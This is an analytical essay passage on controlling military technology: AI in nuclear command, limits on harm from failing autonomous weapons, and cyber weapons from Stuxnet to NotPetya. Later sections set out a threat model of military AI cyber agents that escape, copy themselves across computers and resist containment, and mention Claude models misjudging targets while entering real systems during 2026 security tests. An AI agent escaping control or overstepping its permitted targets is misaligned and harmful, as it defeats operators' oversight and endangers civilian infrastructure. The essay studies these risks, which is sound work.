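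These promises are also less firm than they sound. Saalman points out that China's November 2025 arms control white paper returned to an older, vaguer phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems", without mentioning nuclear ones. It is unclear what China means by human control. The Trump administration had not published its own nuclear posture review by the time of Saalman's survey in February 2026.

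US law addresses AI in nuclear launch only briefly. The *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, declares it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. This means a person has to act before a weapon fires. The same section encourages the use of AI to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. The following year's act added rules on the security and testing of military AI, but none of the provisions highlighted in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers nuclear launch.

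Congress is considering a stricter rule. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only passed committee.

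The UN General Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, covers the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out that no nuclear-weapon state voted for it, and General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are not binding. A UN conference of the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons made a similar appeal in 2026, reported in the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), but none of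 those countries has nuclear weapons.

Governments' promises are strongest on nuclear launch, where the danger seems smallest. Few governments want a machine to start a nuclear war, so they give up little by promising not to build one. AI is useful for warning, intelligence and targeting, but promises about those uses are vague or absent. States also cannot check each other's compliance, because they cannot see from outside how much of a system the software controls.

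### Who would want to automate

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends mostly on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its submarines would survive can wait for better information, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes may prefer a fast but unreliable system to none. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be tempted. Autocrats may have a further reason to automate, because software cannot refuse an order as an officer can. If he is right, the states most likely to take these risks would be the least interested in an agreement to keep humans in control.

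The theory fits the evidence, though Horowitz himself acknowledges that there is little of it. American officials, who can rely on a large submarine force, have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. But the American case only partly supports the theory, because the United States has for decades had submarines that could survive an attack and still keeps the option of launching under attack. Confidence in retaliation may discourage automation without removing the time pressure that makes it attractive.

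AI could weaken a government's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Many land-based missiles are carried on lorries that move to avoid detection. Drones could watch the roads for them, and software could combine the video with satellite images and other data almost as it arrives. At sea, fixed sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines as they pass. A government that believed its enemy could find all its missiles and submarines might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis.

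Horowitz doubts that AI will soon let an attacker track and destroy a country's mobile missile launchers and submarines. A lorry carrying a launcher can drive away after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives. Small underwater drones have little power, and radio signals travel badly through seawater, so following a submarine continuously would take huge numbers of sensors and much better batteries. An attacker would also have to find nearly every launcher and submarine. If it had a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and each attempt were independent, it would have about a 0.5% chance of destroying them all, and on average five would survive.

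The independence assumption matters a lot because software that learned to recognise something all the launchers share, such as the pattern of their escort vehicles, might expose them all at once. A government's fear of this could do damage even if the software didn't work.

Most of this danger would remain without a control failure, though, because software that finds submarines as its operators intend would be at least as destabilising as software that malfunctions. The danger would involve a control failure if the software wrongly indicated that it had found every launcher and the attacker believed it.

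### Direct coupling or influence

Nuclear forces are not evidence that AI is directly coupled to the use of force. Unlike a Patriot interceptor in automatic mode, a US nuclear missile launches only if the President orders it. Even Perimeter, by most accounts, left the launch decision to officers. Poseidon could become an exception, but there is no public evidence that it would choose when to attack.

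They do support a weaker claim, that a software error can influence a decision to launch. The strength of that influence depends on what else the leader knows. A President with a few minutes to decide could depend on the system as heavily as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did, because both the warning and the options would reach him through it. If he has an hour, he can check the warning against other evidence, such as whether anything has exploded.

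The possible harm is also far greater than with autonomous weapons. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They judge that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause one in the near term, given their cost and how many states can produce, and that AI combined with nuclear weapons is much more likely to. Even a slight influence on a launch decision could therefore matter more than full control over a drone. One of the most useful safeguards, which has nothing to do with AI, is to remove the need for a President to fire land-based missiles before they are hit. The President could then wait for the evidence, whether a false warning came from a neural network or a faulty chip.

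## What limits the damage when an autonomous weapon fails

Most weapons can do far less harm than a nuclear missile when they fail, because they soon run out of ammunition or fuel. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how long a correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs therefore has a much higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

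### An upper bound

Scharre gives no formula, but the five parts fit into one. The harm D that a single failing weapon does has an upper bound:

D ≤ h × min(M, r × T, N)

h is the most harm one attack can do, M is the number of munitions on board, r is the number of attacks the weapon can make per hour, and T is the number of hours until someone corrects it or it stops. N is the number of things within its reach that it could mistake for targets. The smallest of the three terms in brackets limits the number of wrong attacks, so a drone with four missiles can make at most four, even if it circles over a city all day. If the drone crashes instead of firing, it counts as a munition.

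If identical weapons share a flaw, the bound on their total damage is the sum of the bounds for each weapon. T then runs until somebody grounds the whole type, and M includes everything crews reload before then.

Suppose that software for hunting enemy radars starts to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and the Harpy for two and a half hours, and each can hit one target. Scharre compares them with a hypothetical autonomous drone that carries several missiles, stays up for 8 to 24 hours and then returns to base. Assume that this drone carries four missiles and flies for 24 hours, and that each of the three weapons comes across a friendly radar once every five hours on average. If the warheads are the same, counting strikes on friendly radars is enough to compare the damage.

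| Weapon | Friendly radars met per unit | Munitions per unit | Average wrong strikes per unit, at most | For 100 units, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARM | 0.015 | 1 | 0.015 | 1.5 |
| Harpy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Drone, one flight | 4.8 | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| Drone, rearmed twice | 14.4 | 12 | 12 | 1,200 |

The HARM and the Harpy carry the same ammunition, so the 33-fold gap between them comes entirely from flight time. The real gap would be wider because the HARM also searches a smaller area. The drone meets more friendly radars than it has missiles, so its ammunition limits the damage until a crew reloads it.

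These figures are upper limits, and the real number of wrong strikes could be much lower. An army with 60 radars can lose at most 60, not 1,200, and its crews would probably stop reloading before the third day. The drone can fire its second, third and fourth missiles without anyone deciding to, but a person has to decide on each launch of a HARM or a Harpy. A crew that learns of a wrong hit can therefore stop launching them, although Harpies already in the air may still strike.

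### Ammunition

Ammunition is the firmest of these limits, because no software fault can create more of it. But a weapon can do a lot of harm with a small part of its ammunition. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives the defence minister's account. Eight twin-barrelled guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. After technicians repaired a stoppage in the gun at the right-hand end, it swung left and fired a burst along the line into the other crews.

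Accounts of the burst differ widely. The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) reported in *9 killed in army horror* that the gun had emptied two 250-round magazines. The minister told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, but that rate, at least 120 shots a second, is hard to believe. Engelbrecht (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds in *Software acquitted*. If that is right, the gun used very little of its ammunition, and nobody had time to stop it.

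The evidence doesn't support the common description of Lohatla as a case of a robot turning on its crew. The gun was in manual mode, in which the crew clamps the barrel in place, and the army's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the gun's turning mechanism. The accident shows how fast a weapon can kill, but it provides little evidence about AI. It also suggests using end-stops, simple physical blocks that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, whatever its computer or gearbox does. Richard Young, a defence technology executive whom Engelbrecht quotes, thought this gun's end-stops were missing.

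### Fuel

Running out of fuel will bring down a runaway aircraft, but not necessarily in a safe place. On 16 August 1956, the US Navy lost control of an unmanned Hellcat, an old fighter it had converted into a radio-controlled target, soon after take-off from the Californian coast. The Hellcat should have flown out to sea, but it turned towards Los Angeles. Two Air Force jets fired 208 unguided rockets at it, and all of them missed. According to The X-Hunters, a website about aircraft wrecks, the jets' automatic firing system failed while they were turning, and the crews then tried to aim by hand without gun sights, which the Air Force had removed a month earlier.

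The Hellcat eventually ran out of fuel and crashed in empty desert, cutting three power lines on the way down. The rockets did far more damage. They started brush fires that took 500 firefighters two days to control, and fragments flew through houses in Palmdale, though nobody was hurt. The Air Force's attempt to shorten T in the formula made the harm worse.

An aircraft can also come down in a much worse place. On 10 March 2022, a Soviet-era Tu-141 reconnaissance drone weighing more than six tonnes crashed in Zagreb, Croatia's capital. The Journal (2022) reports that it probably came from Ukraine and that it fell next to a student residence housing 4,500 people. It had flown over NATO countries for more than an hour at 700 kilometres an hour. It carried a bomb, which left a crater five and a half metres wide. The explosion injured nobody but damaged 96 vehicles, at a cost of about $86,000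 according to Euronews (2022).

Croatian investigators said the drone was trying to land, according to N1's *Prosecutor's office* (2022). Early reports had said it ran out of fuel. Its automatic landing system relied on the fuel level, the distance flown and some preset values. When the system switched on, the drone released a parachute that was not fully attached. Landing by itself is a sensible way for a lost reconnaissance drone to end its flight, but someone had since put a bomb on this one, and nothing in the investigators' description suggests that the system checked what was underneath.

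### Self-destruct and lost-link behaviour

Designers can also program a weapon to make itself safe. It can destroy or disarm itself after a set time or when something goes wrong. An aircraft can also have lost-link behaviour, such as circling, landing or flying home when it loses contact with its operators. These safeguards work only if the parts that carry them out have not failed too.

The 1956 rockets had such a device, which was supposed to disarm any rocket that missed and then slowed below a certain speed. Five days later, 175 were still missing. According to Cougar News, a local California paper, the Air Force warned residents that the missing rockets were still armed and that a slight jolt could set them off.

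On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. Its lost-link behaviour should have returned it to base, according to FlightGlobal (2010), or made it circle, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010). Because of a software fault, the helicopter did neither and flew 23 miles in the wrong direction, into the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators then switched to another ground station and regained control. The Navy put the helicopter about 40 miles from the city in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, so Engadget's headline overstates how close it came.

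The second ground station gave the operators a way to regain control that did not depend on the faulty software. An enemy can remove that option by jamming the radio link. If an army responds to jamming by using drones that continue their attack when the link drops, fuel and ammunition may be the only remaining limits on the damage.

### Geofences

A geofence is a software boundary that a weapon must not cross or must not fire beyond. It limits N in the formula by keeping the weapon away from places where it could do harm. But a geofence only works if the weapon can determine its own position. Most drones get their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or spoof. Without those signals, a drone can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows the longer it flies.

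Through 2026 Ukraine has used thousands of long-range drones against targets in Russia near the Estonian border, and some have strayed into Estonia. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) cites Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, as saying that the 39 incursions took place on 12 days and that most lasted only minutes. Six drones fell on Estonian territory, and one of them hit a power plant's chimney. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed into Estonia. These drones fly preset routes to targets that people have chosen, so they aren't necessarily autonomous weapons, but an autonomous weapon has to navigate in the same way.

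The causes are uncertain. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that Ukraine's foreign minister blamed Russian electronic warfare for deliberately diverting the drones that hit Latvia in May. Herem also allows for mistakes in programming the routes and for damage from Russian air defences. The cause affects whether geofencing would work. A boundary around Estonia would stop a drone whose operator had entered the wrong route, but not one whose navigation system still placed it over Russia because of false signals.

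Governments that want to stop a stray drone face the same problem the Air Force had in 1956. Latvia at first said it had not shot down the drones in May because it could not guarantee the safety of people and buildings below. By August it was shooting them down because, according to the new defence minister, quoted in Lrytas' *Latvija paaiškino, kodėl buvo nuspręsta numušti droną* (2026), nobody could guarantee that a drone would come down in a swamp or a forest. Both risks are real, and which is greater depends on what lies ahead of the drone. Governments often have no chance to choose. Estonia's radars see objects below 100 metres only some of the time, and the authorities still don't know when one of the six fallen drones arrived. Herem estimates that keeping Estonia's air defences ready around the clock in peacetime would take more than 1,000 people.

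### One flaw in many weapons

The limits described so far apply to a single weapon. A common-mode failure multiplies the harm by the number of units that share the flaw, and it also makes mass failures more likely. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten will fail each day, and the chance that 50 or more will is negligible. If they all share one flaw that is triggered on 1% of days, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 will fail on about three or four days a year and none will fail on the rest. An army can plan for ten failures a day much more easily than for 1,000 at once.

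Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew about the date line, but no test had revealed how the software would behave there. Scharre cites figures from 2004 which suggest that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at that rate between 2,000 and 10,000 errors would remain. Most would be harmless, and methods for checking software have improved since, but a single serious error can still cause a failure.

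Weapons of the same type can also share hardware flaws. The inquiry into the Lohatla accident found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of that type, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

Yet only one of those guns malfunctioned. A shared flaw makes weapons fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at about the same time. For the F-22s, the trigger was crossing the date line together. A faulty software update could be another, and so could a trick that an enemy tries along the whole front. Armies can reduce the danger by updating their weapons in stages or by running different software in different units, though this costs money and makes training harder.

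Scharre contrasts this with human error. He argues that people are idiosyncratic, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is broadly right, but training makes soldiers more alike. The Patriot crews, for example, shared a flaw because they had been trained to trust their system.

### Whether such failures end themselves

There is a good case that people worry too much about runaway weapons. A missile can explode only once, and a drone has to land or crash within a day or so. Unlike software that copies itself, a fleet of drones needs people to refuel and reload it, and those people can stop. Past failures support this view. The Lohatla gun stopped within seconds, if the later accounts are right, and the runaway aircraft of 1956, 2010 and 2022 killed nobody. Most of the drones that strayed into Estonia stayed only minutes.

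This argument is hard to fault for single weapons, but these cases are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons in general than they look. None of the systems was choosing its own targets when it went wrong, and the Hellcat and the Fire Scout were unarmed and on test flights. Luck also limited the damage, since the Zagreb drone fell beside a building full of students rather than on it.

Some weapons also last much longer than a drone. A naval mine uses no fuel while it waits, and navies still clear mines from both world wars out of the Baltic Sea. Other weapons could have a similar effect by accident. John Borrie, the UNIDIR researcher, pointed out to Scharre that an armed machine that no longer responds to commands can cause serious trouble without attacking anyone. Scharre likens it to a "mad guard dog" and calls the result "accidental mining", because nobody can safely enter the area.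 With today's drones, the danger would last only until the fuel ran out, but a weapon that could lie dormant on the seabed for years, as Russia's Poseidon might, could keep an area unsafe for that long.

Resupply is a more common way for the damage to exceed these limits. Crews stop reloading only when they know that something is wrong, and in war they often can't see what their weapons have hit. In the example of the radar-hunting drones, each day that the fault went unnoticed would allow up to 400 more wrong strikes. The damage a fleet can do then depends more on how long the army takes to notice the fault and how much it has in its depots than on what each drone can carry.

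The formula also leaves out political harm. On 7 May 2026, two stray Ukrainian drones hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres inside Latvia, damaging four empty tanks and hurting nobody. *Latvia's PM resigns in fallout over stray Ukrainian drones* (Hallam, 2026) reports that both the defence minister and the prime minister had resigned within a week. The drones were not the only cause. *Attempts to form a new government in Latvia* (Zduńczyk, 2026) traces the government's collapse to the defence minister's dismissal, which came after the prime minister and others in the coalition had blamed him for an inadequate response. Hardly anyone would have predicted the collapse from the size of the warheads. This was also a mild case, because the drones belonged to a friendly country that soon admitted they were its own.

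## Military cyber weapons that spread beyond their targets

Fuel and ammunition limit what a runaway drone can do, but they don't limit software. A cyber weapon is software that a state uses to disrupt or damage an opponent's computers or the machines those computers control. Some cyber weapons are worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers without anyone's help.

The upper bound on a failing weapon's harm is h × min(M, r × T, N), but a worm changes two of these terms. The limit M, the munitions on board, no longer applies because a worm can keep copying itself. The attack rate r grows because every infected computer can attack others. If the number of infected computers doubles every hour and defenders take ten hours longer to stop the worm, it will infect about 1,000 times as many computers. The remaining limits are the number of vulnerable computers within reach (N),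 the harm to each one (h) and the time until somebody stops the worm (T). Programmers can write limits on all three into the code.

Cyber weapons exceed their scope in at least four ways. A weapon can spread past its target, a thief can copy and reuse it, its makers can build it without limits, or its effects can reach other people through a system they share with the target.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. By most accounts the United States and Israel made it, though neither has admitted this. The computers that programmed the plant's controllers probably had no internet connection, so the makers could not count on controlling the worm from outside. They designed it to spread by itself, over local networks and on USB sticks, until it reached the right machine.

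The security company Symantec analysed the Stuxnet worm in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) and traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40,000 of them outside Iran.

Hardly any of those computers controlled equipment that Stuxnet could damage. The worm interfered with equipment only if it found a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) from either of two manufacturers. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they ran at the expected speeds before speeding them up and slowing them down. The worm was also set to stop infecting new machines after 24 June 2012. According to an analysis reposted on Seenthis, a link-sharing site, Stuxnet damaged about 1,000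 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges.

The wider spread may not have been a control failure. Symantec calls the infections elsewhere "collateral damage" and suggests that the makers may have accepted them in order to reach the target. An earlier version spread only through project files for the Siemens software, so someone decided to make later versions spread more aggressively.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

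EternalBlue was an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it for a flaw in Windows file sharing, and it worked without the victim clicking on anything. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that it hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

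Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the first wave of WannaCry by accident after about seven hours. Each copy of the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address and quit if it got an answer. This check was probably meant to keep researchers from studying the worm, since their test environments often answer every request. Hutchins registered the address to track the worm and then found that doing so had switched it off. Other versions survived, and in August 2018 a variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

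Somebody else built the worm using an exploit stolen from the NSA, so the NSA did not lose control of a running weapon. But theft has worse consequences for software than for most weapons. A thief can fire a stolen missile only once, whereas anyone with a copy of a stolen exploit can use it on any computer that lacks the fix.

### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. The United States, Britain and several allies attribute it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and sent out the worm through the program's updates. Inside a network, NotPetya spread with EternalBlue and with passwords found in the memory of infected computers. The passwords let it into computers that had Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue. It demanded a ransom, but paying did not bring the files back.

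NotPetya had no expiry date and did not check whether a computer belonged to a Ukrainian organisation. It spread mostly inside companies' own networks instead of across the open internet, and might have stayed in Ukraine if those networks had not extended abroad. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, more than from any earlier cyberattack.

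NotPetya also hit Russian firms, including the oil company Rosneft, so its makers either misjudged how far it would spread or did not much care. It was a control failure only if they misjudged, and no public evidence settles which is true.

### Viasat

About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers broke into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces were among the service's users. The attackers sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

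The service also had customers elsewhere in Europe, including Enercon, a German manufacturer that lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept producing electricity because their controllers could run without the link, but technicians could no longer see or reset faults remotely.

The attack involved no worm, and the commands did what the attackers designed them to do. Bombing the ground station that the modems relied on could also have cut off the turbines, so this kind of spillover is not unique to cyber weapons.

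### Limits written in code

| Case | Check for the right target | Expiry date | Remote stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet | Before sabotage, though not before spreading | Yes | Control servers, which the target computers probably could not reach |
| WannaCry | None | None | A web address, probably by accident |
| NotPetya | None | None | None |
| Viasat | The attackers chose the network | Not needed, as nothing copied itself | The attackers could stop sending commands |

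Stuxnet shows that limits in code can be far more precise than physical ones. The size of a drone's fuel tank limits how far it can fly but not which factory it hits within that range, whereas Stuxnet could infect a computer in an ordinary factory without affecting the machinery.

A weapon's fuel runs out whether or not the designer wants it to, but a limit in code works only if somebody writes it correctly, and anyone who gets hold of the program can remove it. Stuxnet's expiry date, for instance, depended on the clock of each infected computer.

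Remote stops have a further weakness, because defenders can find and block the connection that operators use to halt a weapon. Stuxnet reported to two web addresses, which somebody redirected after its discovery so that its makers could no longer use them to control infected machines. This sensible defence would also have prevented the makers from using those addresses to call the worm off. Makers therefore have to build in the most reliable limits before release. In 2018, CNAS drew a similar lesson from insecure computer systems, arguing that regaining control is extremely costly, and perhaps impossible, once people depend on a technology.

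### The case against military AI cyber agents

Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya all followed fixed instructions. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider what could happen if states replaced such programs with AI agents that plan and carry out whole operations. Their argument has three steps:

1. States will build these agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of cutting off such services gives a state power over its opponents. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", a digital relative of the Soviet Perimeter system.
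2. Rivalry will push states to use the agents before they have tested them fully.
3. An agent that escapes could copy itself, divide its AI model among many computers and keep spare parts in other places. Defenders would have to find every piece.

Dubber and Lazar conclude that losing control of such a cyber agent, to the point of being unable to stop it, could cause a catastrophe even if the agent were not superintelligent. They worry less about runaway robots, because physical limits would make such a failure more like an industrial accident. In a later abstract of the paper, they draw the contrast more strongly, writing that cyber agents "resist containment in ways no physical system can".

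Scharre, whose work on damage potential focused on physical weapons, shares part of this concern. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he predicted that AI adoption would be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare. He expects attackers who tolerate risk to deploy unpredictable agents more readily than cautious defenders.

### What happened in 2026

In 2025, Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They wrote that AI tools could already help with every stage of an attack but were weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network. Criminals and spies have since closed much of that gap.

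In November 2026, Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system compares widely used software before and after each security fix, infers which flaw the fix repairs, writes an exploit and launches it. Organisations had two months to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry, and a system like this could leave them far less time. The hackers, whom Google has not linked to a state, targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google says such tools leave noisy traces.

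Other attacks have come close to the infrastructure that worries Dubber and Lazar. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. Breaking into an operator's computers does not by itself cut off service to its customers. The agents are also fast, as The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports. The attacker in that case was after money.

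States are moving towards using AI in cyber operations. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a 2025 spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive operations. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that the US promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to use AI agents for network "defense and disruption".

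The clearest example of a military project is ECHOTRIBBLE, which the US Army's cyber command has started to develop. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes documents for contractors that describe agents able to move through networks by themselves and "neutralize" targets, which could mean temporarily disabling a threat or deleting it. The work is "primarily focused" on offence. The software would move almost like a worm, from device to device until it found its target, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), which summarises Biddle's article. The command did not answer Biddle's question about how it would prevent accidental damage, but armed forces seldom discuss such projects, so it may still have safeguards.

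These developments support the first step of the argument, that states will build such agents, but not yet the claim that states will aim them mainly at civilian infrastructure. There is less evidence for the second step, because nobody outside these programmes knows how thoroughly states test their agents. In all the attacks described here, the agents seem to have done what their operators wanted, so the attacks show what AI can do but are not evidence that a state would lose control of it.

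### Whether an escaped agent could survive

The third step is the most doubtful, because an AI agent needs powerful computers and older worms did not. Dubber and Lazar put WannaCry and NotPetya at a few hundred kilobytes each. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a 500-kilobyte worm takes 0.04 seconds to copy. An AI model of 500 gigabytes, a plausible size for a capable one, takes about 11 hours. Once copied, the worm runs on any office PC with the right flaw, but the model needs a rack of specialised chips. Computing power therefore limits an agent somewhat as fuel limits a drone, although an agent can steal more computing power.

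An agent can avoid this problem by leaving its model on a central server and sending only small programs into the target's network. But then anyone who shuts down the server stops the agent. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, the provider can close the account.

Dubber and Lazar anticipate the objection about size. They point out that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being caught in time, and suggest that an agent could put its full model only where it found idle chips. They concede that a model divided among distant computers would run slowly, but call this an engineering problem. These points make a hidden copy or two quite believable. They give much less support to the idea of a network too widespread for anyone ever to clear, because every copy would use expensive chips whose owners want them back.

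Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, raised the possibility of a less demanding scenario in Axios' *The Big One* (2026). A state that has already broken into systems critical to food and water supplies could cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent. The agent would only have to make one bad decision where its operators had deliberately put it, and would not need to copy itself or survive for long. Hackers linked to the Chinese government are known to have entered critical US systems.

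### Careful targeting

Stuxnet is the best counterexample to the argument. Its makers programmed it to check for its target and to expire on a set date, and both safeguards seem to have worked. States that fear exposure or retaliation have good reason to take such care.

An AI agent could be more selective than Stuxnet. The worm infected 100,000 computers partly because it could not identify which of them led to Natanz. An agent that can read network maps and emails might reach the controller there through a few dozen machines, and it could recognise a hospital and leave it alone.

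An AI agent could also misjudge what it reads. Stuxnet checked for its target using a fixed rule that engineers could inspect and test in advance, whereas an agent that decides for itself what counts as the target can decide wrongly. Claude models made this kind of mistake when they entered real systems during security tests in 2026. Designers can reduce the danger by setting limits that the agent cannot change, such as a list of permitted networks and an expiry date. Just Security proposes similar safeguards for a new US programme that lets private companies, under federal control, attack foreign criminal groups. These include realistic testing, a narrower set of targets and a built-in way for operators to shut the system down.

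Such limits take time and knowledge to design. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, and they needed detailed plans of the plant. An AI agent is attractive partly because it could attack a network its operators have never studied, but those operators would then know less about what to forbid the agent from doing.

### Stolen parts

WannaCry counts against the argument in a different way, because its builders used an exploit stolen from the NSA. Better security at the NSA might have prevented the theft, but no limit inside an NSA weapon would have stopped someone from putting the exploit into a different program.

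Dubber and Lazar warn that a thief could rebuild a cyber agent from its model alone. The case of ARTEX, a publicly available AI hacking tool, suggests that such software is also hard to withdraw. Its creator withdrew it on 8 October 2026, but the FBI says that modified copies and a paid edition remain in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor that could have let someone into its users' own systems.

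The further armed forces are ahead of criminals, the more a theft from them would matter. In 2017 the NSA had an exploit that few others could have made. If criminals can now automate the search for flaws with models that anyone can download, a stolen military AI agent would give them less of an advantage, and the danger would depend less on what armed forces do.

### Civilian worms

The clearest early case of a control failure in software was a civilian worm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to spread quietly across the internet. It copied itself onto the same machines again and again until they slowed to a halt. Within a day it had infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of those online. Morris had expected repeated infections to be a problem and added a check to limit them, but he set the limit too loosely.

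States mainly added skill and a willingness to destroy to the 2017 attacks. WannaCry needed an exploit from one of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies, and NotPetya's makers gave up any chance of collecting ransoms by making the files unrecoverable. Criminals usually want their victims to be able to pay, but they can still disrupt essential services without meaning to. In 2021, a ransomware gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days.

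None of these attacks came near the level of harm that Dubber and Lazar consider catastrophic. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of catastrophe. NotPetya cost billions of dollars but caused no confirmed deaths. To kill as many people as the tsunami, a cyber agent would probably have to cut off power or water across a large region for weeks, while engineers failed to restore them by hand. Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend manual controls and divided networks for essential services. Utilities could adopt these measures without knowing which threat to expect, because they would help against an escaped military agent, a criminal gang or a careless student.

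## Whether military systems face more hostile pressure than civilian ones

The worms of 2017 did much of their damage in hospitals and shipping offices. This fits badly with premise 2 if the premise means that military AI stands out because opponents try to make it err. Scharre defends the premise by comparing weapons with nuclear power plants and spacecraft, where everyone involved wants the system to work and no enemy is trying to sabotage it. Those comparisons favor the premise because they leave out civilian systems that have opponents, such as a bank's fraud filter or a public chatbot. Scharre also gives a civilian example, the flash crash of 2010. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with using software to manipulate the market, and a regulator said his conduct had helped create the conditions for the crash.

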